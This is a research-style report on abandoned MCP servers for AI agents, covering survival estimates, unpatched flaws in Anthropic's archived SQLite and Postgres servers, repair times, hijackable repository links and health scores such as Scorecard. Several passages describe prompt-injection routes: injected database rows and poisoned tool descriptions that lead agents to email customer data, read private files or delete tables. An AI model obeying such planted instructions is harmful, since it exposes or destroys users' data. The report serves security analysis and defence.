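Servers can also disappear within days, too soon to call them abandoned. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* found 464 live servers on the public internet, and three days later 193 of them (41.6%) were unreachable. The study attributes this mainly to short-lived deployments, such as previews of unfinished work, automated tests and programs on developers' laptops. A single failed check is therefore weak evidence of abandonment, and a researcher would need to repeat the test over weeks and look for other signs, such as unanswered reports.

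A server can also stay online after its developers abandon the code. *Exposed by Design* reports that when developers were notified of security flaws, some fixed them within 24 hours and others did not reply for weeks. Some had abandoned the repository while the server was still publicly available. A test of whether the endpoint responds would count such a server as healthy, although nobody was left to repair it.

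### How many servers can be made to run?

Another approach is to download the code and try to start it. *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 56,053 distinct servers from eight public sources. An automated agent worked out what software each server needed and packaged the two together. If this failed, the agent read the error messages and tried again, up to a limit. The researchers then checked whether each packaged server started and could return its list of tools. By December 2025, 16,356 servers (29%) had passed.

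Seven months later, many of the same researchers published a larger collection. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) reported 64,611 unique servers and got more than 37,288 to run. If the second figure also counts only unique servers, the share that ran had doubled to about 58%.

New servers can't account for most of this increase. The collection had grown by 8,558 servers. If it still contained all the old ones, at least 12,000 of them must have gone from failing to working, even if every new server ran. Their developers are very unlikely to have all repaired them. The researchers had built a more capable system in which several agents diagnosed and fixed the faults that kept servers from starting. The share of servers that run therefore depends on how much repair work somebody is willing to do.

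Ordinary users have a harder time getting servers to run. *MCPEvol-Bench* found 1,461 servers on npm but could deploy only 515 (35%). Some of the rest may have been broken, but others probably needed something the researchers didn't have. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) attributes such failures to packaging, missing dependencies, unclear startup instructions and services that require a login. Even among 35 servers that it had already started successfully, two failed on a second attempt.

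Well-maintained servers can look abandoned because they require a login. A server for a commercial database, for example, won't work without an account. *MCPEvol-Bench* notes that servers which need such credentials usually receive more frequent updates, because dedicated companies or institutions maintain them. Counting every server that fails to start as abandoned would wrongly include some of the best-supported ones and miss abandoned servers that still start.

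### Estimating abandonment over time

Young projects make all of these counts harder to interpret. A server published last month has had almost no time to be abandoned, so including it lowers the share counted as abandoned without showing that servers last. Survival analysis deals with this problem. Medical researchers developed it to study patients whom they could follow for different lengths of time.

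Suppose a researcher follows 100 servers from release. Developers abandon 10 in the first six months. Another 30 are only six months old when the study ends, so the researcher can't follow them any longer. The researcher follows the remaining 60 for another six months, during which developers abandon 12.

| Period | Servers followed | Abandoned | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 100 | 10 | 90% |
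| Second half-year | 60 | 12 | 80% |

Dividing the 22 abandoned servers by the original 100 gives 22%, which is too low because it treats all 30 servers that left as if they had survived the second half-year. Excluding those 30 gives 22 out of 70, or 31%, which is too high because it doesn't count that they survived the first half-year.

The standard solution, called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses each server for as long as the researcher can follow it. If dᵢ is the number of servers abandoned in period i and nᵢ the number followed during that period, the estimated share that survives all the periods is

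S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here that gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so an estimated 28% are abandoned within a year. Counting servers gives the same result. Ten were abandoned in the first half-year and 90 survived. If a fifth of those 90 are abandoned in the second half-year, as happened among the 60 that the researcher could follow, that adds 18, for a total of 28.

The estimate depends on the 30 servers being similar to the 60. That is plausible if the 30 left only because they were younger, unless newer servers were more often quick experiments. It is much less plausible if they left because their repositories had disappeared. The true figure would be 52% if developers had abandoned all 30 in the second half-year, and 22% if they had abandoned none. Nearly 15% of linked repositories are missing from the official registry, so a study that treated every missing repository as unobserved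 could badly underestimate abandonment.

The researcher also has to decide how long a project must be inactive before it counts as abandoned. If the rule is six months without a commit, no server can qualify until it is at least six months old, and a finished tool that needs no changes, such as a temperature converter, will eventually be counted by mistake. The researcher also needs a rule for projects that resume after a long break. Adjusting for the servers' different ages won't fix errors caused by a poor definition of abandonment.

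Chidambaram and colleagues recorded when each repository was created and last changed, which would be enough for a first estimate. But their search covered only repositories that were still online and not archived in June 2026. It missed projects that developers had deleted before then, which would make survival look better than it was. A reliable study would need to list new servers each month and keep checking all of them, including those that disappear.

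Hasan and colleagues cite older research showing that more than 20% of open-source projects become inactive within their first year and nearly half by their fourth. If MCP servers follow a similar pattern, most of the abandonment among those published in the 2026 wave has yet to happen.

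## What happens to people who rely on an abandoned tool?

An abandoned tool usually keeps working at first, so its users may not notice for months that nobody maintains it. Problems start when someone finds a flaw that nobody will fix, when a service the tool relies on changes, or when a stranger takes over the project's name. The best-documented examples are two database servers that Anthropic published to demonstrate MCP and later archived.

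### The SQLite server and its copies

SQLite is a small database program that keeps its data in one file. Anthropic's SQLite server let an agent read and change such a database. Anthropic archived the server on 29 May 2025, and thirteen days later the security company Trend Micro privately reported a flaw in it. According to Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and the flaw was therefore "out of scope", and it planned no repair.

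The flaw allows SQL injection, which means an outsider's text can run as a database command. Trend Micro gives the example of a company that stores customers' support requests in the database. An attacker could submit a request that creates a second one containing instructions for the agent. The second request would already be marked as open, so it would skip any check on new requests. An agent that later works through the open requests might follow the instructions and email customer data to the attacker.

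The danger of this attack depends on what else the agent can read and do. The attack works only if the agent handles text from strangers and can also send email. A developer who uses the server on its own with a test database gives an attacker no obvious way in.

Nobody has published a count of how many people run the SQLite server. Trend Micro reports that people had forked or copied it more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it, and concludes that the flawed code is now inside thousands of agents. That figure probably counts copies of Anthropic's whole collection of example servers, including copies made by people who only wanted to change the Slack server. A fork copies an entire repository, and PyPI's *A simple SQLite MCP server* shows that Anthropic built the package from the repository for the collection. That repository already had 660 forks in December 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms'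 *Model Context Protocol Servers*.

Repairing the original would not have repaired its forks, because each fork is a separate project whose owner has to notice the repair and copy it over. A scanner that looks up packages by name may also miss the flawed code if someone has published it under another name.

PyPI now marks the package as archived, with no new releases expected. The latest version was released on 25 April 2025, before Trend Micro's report, so no published version contains a fix made in response to it. In April 2026 the package was still being downloaded 8,890 times a week, according to DepScope's page *mcp-server-sqlite*. The page listed no known vulnerabilities, so a user who checked it would have found no warning about the flaw.

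### The Postgres server and its unpublished repair

Anthropic's server for PostgreSQL (Postgres), a database that many companies use for their main records, was supposed to let an agent read data without changing it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the server ran every request in read-only mode but accepted several commands in a single request, and one of them could switch that mode off. An outsider who could influence the agent's requests might then delete every table.

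The fix took only a few lines of code. It made the server accept one command at a time and close its database connection after each request, so that one user's settings could not affect the next user. Anthropic added the fix to its source code but did not publish it in the package that people install.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic publishes the first version, which contains the flaw |
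| 27 November 2024 | A security researcher reports the flaw |
| About 5 December 2024 | Anthropic publishes version 0.6.2, the last on npm, with the flaw still in it |
| 1 April 2025 | A Datadog engineer, unaware of the first report, reports the flaw again and supplies a repair |
| 9 April 2025 | The engineer sends the repair to Zed Industries, which has its own fork and publishes a repaired version that day |
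| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic repairs its source code and archives the project |
| 10 July 2025 | Anthropic marks the package as deprecated, meaning that people should stop using it |

The December date comes from wei, who develops a scanner for MCP packages and counted 541 days without a release as of 30 May 2026. The other dates come from Datadog Security Labs.

Anthropic repaired its source code 183 days after the first report. Zed had an easier job because an engineer sent it a finished repair, but the same engineer had sent Anthropic one 58 days before Anthropic acted. This is confusing for users because Anthropic's archived code contains the repair, but the package they install still has the flaw.

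Zed's repair does not reach those users either, because its fork has a different name on npm. Volunteers can't publish a repair under the original name unless the owner lets them or the registry transfers the name. Third Bit's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* notes that PyPI and npm both have procedures for disputes over package names, but that they routinely take longer than making a fork with a new name. Repairs to abandoned packages therefore tend to appear under new names that existing users aren't looking for.

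### Who still downloads the Postgres server?

Downloads of the Postgres package grew after Anthropic deprecated it.

| Period | Downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, before deprecation | 81,935 a month | Ecosyste.ms |
| August 2025 | 21,000 a week, or about 91,000 a month | Datadog Security Labs |
| November 2025 | 100,059 a month | Pauly |
| April 2026 | 61,057 a week, or about 265,000 a month | Socket |
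| Spring 2026 | 312,391 a month | Pauly |

The early figures come from *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* by Ecosyste.ms, which collects package data. The weekly figure for 2026 comes from Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres*, and the highest figure from Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*. Pauly sells a competing product and has a reason to make the problem look large, but Socket's figure also shows a steep rise.

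The most recent description, from August 2026, is by Yaw Labs, which makes a competing server. Socket's *@yawlabs/postgres-mcp* reproduces Yaw Labs' statement that npm has never carried a fixed version of Anthropic's package. Yaw Labs puts downloads at only about 20,000 a week, but this figure may be out of date because it is close to Datadog's from a year earlier.

As with LiteLLM, these numbers do not show how many people use the server. About 500 automated systems, each installing the package 20 times a day, could produce the highest figure. Pauly attributes the downloads to demonstrations, automated tests, new projects and a growing number of teams that connect the server to real data, but nobody has measured how many come from each.

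Many users would also be hard for an attacker to harm. To delete data, an attacker needs a way to influence the agent's requests and a database account that can make changes. Datadog recommends a read-only account, which prevents deletion even if the server is flawed. An attacker could still change the settings of a shared connection so that other people's requests fail.

The downloads show that a fix published on npm could have reached many installations without any effort from users, because the package's instructions launch it without pinning a version.

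Users may not have seen the warnings. Datadog and Ecosyste.ms both record the package as deprecated, but Pauly found no notice on its npm page that Anthropic had archived it, and wei was still asking for a deprecation notice in May 2026. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Even if npm's installer prints a warning, a host that starts the server in the background may never show it to the user. wei also found that the package doesn't link to its source repository, where Anthropic put its clearest warning.

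### Did Anthropic owe users a repair?

Anthropic's defence is that it offered these servers as examples and told people so. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes the reference servers as educational examples that are not ready for production, meaning real use by customers or staff. Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* reproduces the notice on the archive, which gives no security guarantees and no promise of further repairs. A maintainer said that archiving the SQLite server would reduce the team's workload and let it focus on fewer servers. Publishing free example code does not normally commit a company to maintaining it forever, and an explicit notice is much better than none.

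But users get contradictory directions. The archive's notice sends anyone who needs a server for production to the active repository, although the security policy says the reference servers aren't meant for production. According to Pauly, the active repository has seven servers, none of which connects to Postgres. The old package also still carries the protocol's official name on npm, which many people will reasonably take as a recommendation.

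The defence that the servers were examples is much stronger for SQLite than for Postgres. Trend Micro reported the SQLite flaw after Anthropic had archived the code. Anthropic learned of the Postgres flaw six months before it archived that server, and the repair was already in its source code. An example server's status is a good reason not to add features or promise support, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left a finished repair unpublished.

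### How long do repairs take?

These two servers were unusual because Anthropic had formally archived them. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. Of these, 35 came from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, as of February 2026, and 18 from public issue reports for 100 popular servers. In 27 of the 53, an attacker could make the server run commands of their choice.

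The researchers sorted the maintainers' reactions into four categories.

| Reaction | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repair with high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
| Repair with low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
| Reply without a repair | 9 | 17.0% |
| No reply | 3 | 5.7% |

Maintainers repaired 41 of the vulnerabilities and left 12 unrepaired. The repairs took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report. The 12 unrepaired vulnerabilities had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped collecting data.

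The 37.3 days is the average time to a completed repair, while the 92.3 days is how long the unrepaired cases had lasted so far, on average. If the researchers had waited another 30 days and seen no new repairs, the second average would have risen to 122.3 days.

The average repair time for repaired vulnerabilities also underestimates how long users should expect to wait, because it leaves out slow repairs of recent flaws. For example, a flaw reported ten days before data collection ended could count toward the average only if the maintainer repaired it within those ten days.

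As with the abandoned servers in the previous section, the solution is to use the time for which researchers could follow each case. If an open flaw has the same chance of repair every day, the average time to repair is the total number of days that all the flaws were open, divided by the number of repairs:

(41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) / 41 ≈ 64 days

A rough estimate of 64 days is fairer than either published average. It is still optimistic if some maintainers have left for good, because the flaws in their tools will never be repaired and the chance of a repair falls as time passes.

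Shi and colleagues call the response generally slow and inadequate, but their figures are more mixed. Maintainers replied about all but three of the flaws and repaired 77% of them. For comparison, *What About Our Bug?* examined 30,340 bug reports for 500 of the npm packages that other packages depend on most, and found a median responsiveness of 70%. Security flaws are more urgent than ordinary bugs, so the two figures aren't equivalent, but they don't suggest that maintainers of MCP servers are unusually unresponsive.

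The sample probably leaves out the worst cases. Researchers are more likely to examine popular servers, and an abandoned server with few users may have serious flaws that nobody has reported. Shi and colleagues also measured repair time only until a maintainer changed the source code. The Postgres server shows that such a change may never reach the published package. Even a change that reaches users may not work, since 4 of the 41 repaired flaws were still exploitable.

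### When something else changes

An abandoned tool can also stop working when a service it connects to changes. Of the 14 servers in Anthropic's archive, nine connect to services such as Slack, GitHub and Google Maps. If one of these services changes how programs log in or request data, the old server may fail, and nobody will adapt it. The SQLite server is less exposed to such changes because it works with a file on the user's own machine.

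Changes in its dependencies may still break the SQLite server. As the first section described, version 2.0 of the Python SDK broke other example servers that set no upper limit on the SDK version. If the SQLite server also sets no limit, a fresh installation would combine its code from April 2025 with an SDK from July 2026 or later. Whether the server would then crash depends on which parts of the SDK it uses.

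Pinning every dependency avoids this problem but preserves any flaws in the old versions. Users of an abandoned tool may therefore have to choose between new dependencies that could break it and old ones that could be unsafe. A maintainer would normally adapt the tool to the new versions.

An abandoned tool that keeps working despite a flaw is often more dangerous than one that breaks, because users notice when a tool breaks and look for an alternative. The Postgres server can return correct answers for years with no sign of its flaw.

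### Names that a stranger can claim

When developers delete or rename their GitHub accounts, someone else may be able to take over old links to their projects. Li and Gao measured this risk in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, using data from June and July 2025. They checked the links on four registries that list servers without storing the code, and found 1,379 dead ones.

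GitHub makes the name of a deleted account available again after 90 days. An attacker could register the name and create a repository with the same title as the old one, which would make the dead link work again. The registry would then present the attacker's code as the original developer's server. Li and Gao found that 212 of the dead links (15.4%) led to accounts that no longer existed and whose names were available to register.

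Renamed accounts create a similar opportunity while the link still works. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, but the redirection ends if someone claims the old account name and creates a repository with the same name as the original. Li and Gao found 304 such links. In 139 cases, the developer seemed to have relisted the server under the new account name, so users would see two entries and might choose the old one.

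These 516 links amount to about 1% of the 52,539 servers listed in the four registries. They give attackers an opportunity, but the paper reports no actual takeovers. The number of dead links that an attacker could claim immediately may be lower than 212, because the test checked only that an account no longer existed. Some owners could have deleted their accounts less than 90 days earlier, too recently for anyone else to claim them.

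A takeover would put at risk people who follow the registry's link or whose software fetches code directly from GitHub. It would not affect people who already have a copy of the server and don't update it. It also would not give the attacker control of a package on npm or PyPI, where the developer has a separate account.

With an agent, the new owner might not need to write malicious code, because the model reads each tool's description and the owner can put instructions there. Li and Gao tested this on four hosts with three models from 2024 and 2025, and most combinations of host and model could be led to read private files or misuse other tools. Newer models may resist such instructions better, but a user who trusted the original developer would have no reason to expect them.

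Li and Gao also found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had accidentally included in public setup examples on MCP.so. Five still worked in July 2025, and anyone who found one of those could have changed the developer's existing projects without claiming a name. Li and Gao reported the problem, and when they repeated the search, they found only one token, which had expired. A developer who has abandoned a project is less likely to notice a leaked token or an unexpected change.

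### Can another maintainer rescue a project?

Abandonment isn't always permanent. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied what happened when popular GitHub projects lost all their core developers. They started with the 500 most-starred projects in each of six programming languages, then removed those with short or incomplete histories, those that weren't software, and those their owners had labelled as unmaintained. This left 1,932 projects.

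To identify core developers, the researchers estimated each project's truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. Their program worked out who had created and changed each file, then looked for the smallest group of main authors who together covered at least half the files. In 57% of the projects, that group was a single person.

The researchers counted a developer as gone if the project's latest commit came at least a year after that developer's last one. By this measure, 315 projects (16%) lost all their core developers at least once, and 128 of those (41%) later gained at least one new core developer. In 86% of these recoveries, only one took over.

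The true recovery rate could be lower because the definition excludes some of the most completely abandoned projects. If a project's only developer stops and nobody else ever contributes, the latest commit is still that developer's own, so the project isn't counted. However, some projects had lost their developers only recently and may have recovered after the study ended. Some apparent departures were probably long breaks, since 18% of core developers had at some point gone more than a year between commits.

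Users may also have to wait a long time for a new core developer, and a serious flaw might go unrepaired in the meantime. Of the recoveries, 64% happened within a year, so only about 26% of the projects that lost their core developers had a new one by then.

MCP servers seem less likely to recover than the projects in this sample. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 of the new core developers, and the most common reason for taking over, given by 53% of those who answered, was that they used the software. A server with a few dozen users therefore has few people who might take it over. Those who volunteer may lack permission to change the original project, a barrier that 19% mentioned. The servers' age is also worrying, because 59% of the losses happened in a project's first two years, and almost all MCP servers are still that young.

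### When the new maintainer is the threat

When a single newcomer takes over an abandoned project, its users depend on that person's honesty. In 2018 the maintainer of `event-stream`, a popular npm package, handed it over to a volunteer. The volunteer then added code to steal cryptocurrency, as *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) recounts.

The attack on xz Utils, a compression program included in many Linux systems, took more patience. A contributor spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust, became a co-maintainer and hid a backdoor in two releases in early 2024. An engineer investigating unusually slow logins happened to find it before most Linux users had received those releases.

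In both cases, the attacker had permission to publish, so replacing stolen credentials would not have helped, and the attacker's releases would have passed a check that they came from an authorised maintainer. Users who automatically installed the newest version were more exposed than those who stayed on an old one. The opposite is true when a trustworthy newcomer publishes a repair.

Malicious handovers are probably rare compared with honest ones, although nobody seems to have counted them. They matter for agent tools because a server may already have access to a company's email or database when its maintainer changes. The new maintainer can gain that access by publishing an ordinary update, without persuading anyone to install something new.

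### Do users leave abandoned packages?

Most users of an abandoned package keep it. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues studied 28,100 npm packages that had at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. They counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers said so, for example by archiving the repository, or if it had at least two years of regular activity followed by two years with none. They then searched almost all public code for active projects that depended directly on an abandoned package when its maintenance ended.

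Maintainers abandoned 15% of the packages during the six years. This is probably an underestimate, because the researchers could detect silent abandonment only in the middle two years, for which they had enough data from before and after. Only 18% of the exposed projects removed the abandoned dependency.

Miller and colleagues found that developers were about as slow to install ordinary updates as to remove abandoned packages, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean they consider abandonment unimportant. The paper cites an earlier estimate that half of projects take almost 14 months to install a security patch. Projects that removed abandoned packages also tended to update their dependencies regularly. Some developers deliberately wait until something breaks, which is reasonable for a small package with no access to anything sensitive.

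At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package if its maintainers had announced its end as they were if it had been abandoned silently. If 15% of projects would remove a silently abandoned package over some period, a difference of that size means about 23% would remove one with a notice. This is a correlation, and packages with a notice may differ in other ways, but a notice takes so little time to write that even a small effect would justify it.

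The growth in downloads of the Postgres server doesn't contradict this finding. Miller and colleagues followed projects that already used a package, while download counts also include new users. New users may be following an old tutorial or a chatbot's suggestion and never see the notice.

Some of these results should apply to agent tools, but users may respond at a different speed. In interviews with 22 open-source maintainers, *Designing Abandabot* found that the effect of abandonment depended on how deeply a project had integrated the package, how important its function was, whether alternatives existed and what outside pressures the project faced. By this standard, an MCP server is often easy to replace, because the host connects to it through a standard protocol and may need only a new line in its settings. This could make users respond faster. But agent applications have no standard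 file that lists their MCP servers, as the first section explained, so a company could respond more slowly because it may not know that it depends on an abandoned one.

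## Can visible signs of health identify unsafe tools?

People who can't review an MCP server's code before installing it have to judge it by visible signs such as its stars and downloads, the date of the last commit, the number of maintainers and whether it has a licence. These signs can help a user guess whether anyone will repair the tool, but in the largest test on MCP servers they were of little use for identifying which ones contained risky code. Nobody appears to have tested whether they predict hijackings.

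### What the usual signs measure

Stars and downloads measure popularity. A GitHub star remains after the person who gave it stops using the tool, and repeated automated installations inflate download counts. A recent commit shows that a person or an automated account changed the code, but not that anyone reads bug reports. A project with several maintainers can continue if one leaves, but each person who can publish releases adds an account that an attacker could steal. A licence sets out what others may legally do with the code and has no direct connection with security.

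Owners can also fake some of these signs. In July 2022, researchers at the security company Checkmarx warned that people can forge the dates and authors in a commit history, so that a new repository looks old or appears to have well-known contributors (described in Zahan, 2025, *Evaluation of Security Practices Towards the Enhancement of Software Supply Chain Security*).

### How Scorecard computes a result

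OpenSSF Scorecard is a free program that checks a repository for good security practices and combines the results into one score. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, launched it in November 2020 to save people from assessing packages by hand, according to *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022). *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) reports that by August 2025 it had 20 checks and ran 18 of them by default. None of the default checks measures stars or downloads.

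Each check gives a score from 0 to 10, or −1 if Scorecard can't find enough evidence. The overall score is a weighted average that leaves out every −1. The weight is 10 for checks on critical risks, 7.5 for high risks, 5 for medium risks and 2.5 for low risks.

The check called Maintained uses a simple formula, which Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard*, set out in full. It counts commits over the past 90 days, plus issues and comments from the project's owners, members and collaborators:

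Maintained = 10 × (commits + issue activity) / (90/7)

Scorecard rounds the result and caps it at 10. Since 90/7 is about 12.9, thirteen commits are enough for a 10, even if they were all made in one afternoon and only corrected spelling. Archived projects and projects less than 90 days old both get 0, so a new MCP server gets the same score as an abandoned one.

Suppose a server's repository had five commits and two comments from its owner in the past 90 days. The formula gives 5.4, which rounds to 5. To keep the example short, suppose Scorecard runs only six checks.

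| Check | What it looks for | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintained | Recent activity | 5 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Code-Review | A second person who approves changes | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Vulnerabilities | Known flaws in the code or its dependencies (here, one) | 9 | 7.5 | 67.5 |
| Security-Policy | Instructions for reporting flaws | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| License | A recognised licence | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
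| Signed-Releases | Releases with a digital signature | −1 | – | – |
| Total | | | 30 | 130 |

The overall score is 130/30, or 4.3. If the project had published unsigned releases on GitHub, Signed-Releases would score 0 instead of −1, and the overall score would fall to 130/37.5, or 3.5. If the maintainer took three months off, Maintained would drop to 0 and the overall score to 3.1, with no change to the code.

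A score of 4.3 is well above the median of 2.0 that Zahan found among 145,817 npm packages. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports a median of 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains some of the most widely used open-source software, and 2.9 for research software.

Scores are low partly because developers skip these practices and partly because Scorecard can't detect them. Code-Review requires a second person, so a project with one maintainer can't pass it. The check for automated code analysis detects only a few tools. Signed-Releases checks for releases on GitHub, but most npm developers publish through npm, and about 98% of the packages in Zahan's study got −1. Published scores can also be wrong. Zahan found repositories with a perfect 10 for Vulnerabilities in Scorecard's public dataset, but running Scorecard directly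 on some of them at the same time revealed known flaws.

### Measures without an overall score

CHAOSS (Community Health Analytics in Open Source Software), a Linux Foundation project founded in 2017 according to *PVAC* (2024), publishes a catalogue of measures. It has no overall score and encourages people to choose the measures that suit their purpose. These include the age of open issues, the "bus factor" (another name for the truck factor that Avelino and colleagues estimated), and Libyears, which measures how far a program's dependencies lag behind their newest versions.

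This flexibility leaves users with the hardest part, which is choosing the measures. *How to characterize the health of an Open Source Software project?* (2022) notes that CHAOSS gives no instructions for doing so. *Measuring the Invisible* (2026), a study of whether grants from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency improved open-source projects, shows one way. The researchers started with the work each project had promised, turned it into goals and questions, and only then chose CHAOSS measures to answer them. Someone choosing an MCP server could likewise start by asking whether anyone would fix a flaw they reported, which would lead them to check the age of open issues rather than the number of stars.

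Choosing a single measure without such a question doesn't work well. *Individual context-free online community health indicators* (2023) concluded that individual indicators without context fail to identify sustainable projects. CHAOSS is also better for studying a few projects closely than for searching through thousands. According to *An Introduction to Software Ecosystems* (2023), its two main programs, Augur and GrimoireLab, were not designed for collections of that size.

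### Do high scorers have fewer vulnerabilities?

An early study, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022), compared the Scorecard scores of 2,422 npm and PyPI packages with their numbers of reported vulnerabilities. Each extra point of overall score was associated with half a vulnerability more, the opposite of what Scorecard's designers would hope. The overall score explained only 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts between packages, and the individual checks together explained at most 12%.

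This doesn't mean that good practices cause flaws. The packages averaged 72 million downloads over a year, and popular packages attract more people who look for and report flaws. The study also counted vulnerabilities from each package's whole history but took the score on a single date, so some projects may have improved their practices because of an earlier flaw.

A more basic problem is that Zahan and colleagues kept only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, which were 0.25% of the about 958,500 they had scores for. Their study therefore can't show whether packages with high scores are more likely to have no reported vulnerabilities. *DCI* (2026), which proposes a different trust score, still cites the result in its assessment of Scorecard.

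A larger study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), found the opposite. It examined 146,951 npm packages, including those with no known flaws, and counted the open vulnerabilities in each package and its dependencies. It compared packages that scored above the median with lower-scoring ones of similar age, size and popularity. The high scorers had 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities on average, but they took 74.7 days longer to replace a vulnerable dependency after a fixed version came out.

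Zahan's dissertation revised the analysis later that year and reversed the second result. High scorers now replaced vulnerable dependencies 216.8 days sooner, instead of 75 days later, and had 5.2 fewer open vulnerabilities. The revision compared the top quarter of packages with the rest and accounted for the time since each package's last commit. Both versions had data on replacement times for only about 15% of the packages. Because the estimate depends heavily on the method, neither replacement figure is a good basis for choosing a package.

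In both versions, packages with high scores have fewer open vulnerabilities, but this may be partly because the score includes a check for vulnerabilities. The researchers took their vulnerability counts from that same Scorecard check. A package gets 10 on it with no known vulnerabilities and 0 with ten or more. The check has a weight of 7.5, and the weights of all 18 checks add up to 105, so that difference changes the overall score by 10 × 7.5/105, or 0.7 points. Without the six checks that are inconclusive for most npm packages, it changes the score by 1.1 points. A typical package scored 2.0, and the top quarter began at about 3. Unless Zahan recalculated the overall score without this check, some packages were in the top quarter because they had few vulnerabilities.

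The results for small projects matter most for agent tools, since most MCP servers are small. Among small packages, those with high scores took 146 days longer to install ordinary updates than those with low scores, and the gap was almost the same among rarely downloaded packages. The high-scoring packages still replaced vulnerable dependencies sooner.

None of these studies recorded scores first and then checked which packages were later found to have flaws. That would be the fairest test of whether a score can predict flaws.

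### A census of the official registry

Kraishan tested visible signs of health on MCP servers themselves. The official registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 of them (66%), taking up to 40 files from each repository. A program searched these files for 31 patterns that suggest a security weakness. It found at least one pattern in 2,183 servers (15.2%) and at least one high-severity pattern in 1,599 (11.1%).

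The most common weakness by far was unauthenticated network exposure, such as a server that accepts connections from any machine or has its login check turned off. Kraishan attributes much of this exposure to the default settings in templates that developers copy.

A pattern match can be a false alarm. A line that turns off the login check, for example, is dangerous on a public server but may be harmless in a program that only its owner can reach. Kraishan therefore checked 294 of the findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes of weakness. The share that were real is the scanner's precision for that class, and multiplying the share of servers flagged by the precision gives a corrected estimate. For network exposure, 30 of the 42 findings were real, a precision of 0.71, which lowers the estimated share of affected servers from 9.57% to about 6.8%.

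| Weakness | Servers flagged | Real findings, out of 42 | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 9.57% | 30 | 6.8% |
| Unpinned dependency | 2.96% | 39 | 2.8% |
| Command injection (outside text that runs as a command) | 1.06% | 7 | 0.2% |
| Token passthrough (a user's credential sent on to another service) | 0.68% | 33 | 0.5% |

Correcting the high-severity classes in this way reduces their combined share from 11.1% to about 7.6%. The paper gives an overall precision of 56%, which weights rare and common weaknesses equally. Weighting each weakness by the number of servers that had it gives a precision of about 68%.

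One person did all the labelling, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed. Cases that were impossible to decide counted as false alarms, which makes the corrected figures conservative.

Kraishan also checked 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two had a real weakness. The paper treats this 1.7% miss rate as small, but the study scanned 248,817 files. If the 120 files were typical, the scanner missed weaknesses in about 4,100 files, compared with 4,719 findings in total. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but even the low end of the paper's interval implies more than 1,000 such files. The true share of servers with a weakness could therefore be well above 7.6%.

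Other scanners give very different results, and a test of visible signs is only as reliable as the scanner used to classify servers as unsafe. Chen and colleagues report that existing scanners labelled 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, that fewer than half of the sampled alerts were real and that the scanners often disagreed. Kraishan found no server with tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. Hasan and colleagues reported it in 5.5% of the early servers they studied, whose development looked healthy.

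### Which signs went with a finding?

Kraishan used logistic regression to estimate how each sign relates to the chance of a high-severity finding when the other signs stay the same. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For example, a chance of 11.1% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 8, or 0.125. An odds ratio of 2 would double those odds to 0.25, which is a chance of 20%.

| Sign | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
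|---|---|---|
| Stars, per log unit | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Files scanned, per log unit | 1.94 | 1.81 to 2.09 |
| Age of repository, per log unit | 1.38 | 1.29 to 1.48 |
| Changed in the past 180 days | 1.22 | 0.89 to 1.68 |
| Archived | 1.52 | 1.05 to 2.21 |
| Has a licence | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.19 |

Stars range from none to many thousands, so the model uses the natural logarithm of one plus the number of stars. Each one-unit increase in this value multiplies the odds of a high-severity finding by 0.78. A server with 1,000 stars has a value of 6.9, so its odds are 0.78^6.9, or about 0.18, times those of an otherwise equal server with no stars. If the server with no stars had an 11.1% chance of a high-severity finding, the server with 1,000 stars would have a chance of about 2%. A server with ten stars has 0.55 times the odds of one with none.

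Kraishan calls this weak protection, though the reduction from 11% to 2% is substantial. Few users can benefit from it, however, because half of the scanned servers have no stars, so stars can't help anyone choose among them.

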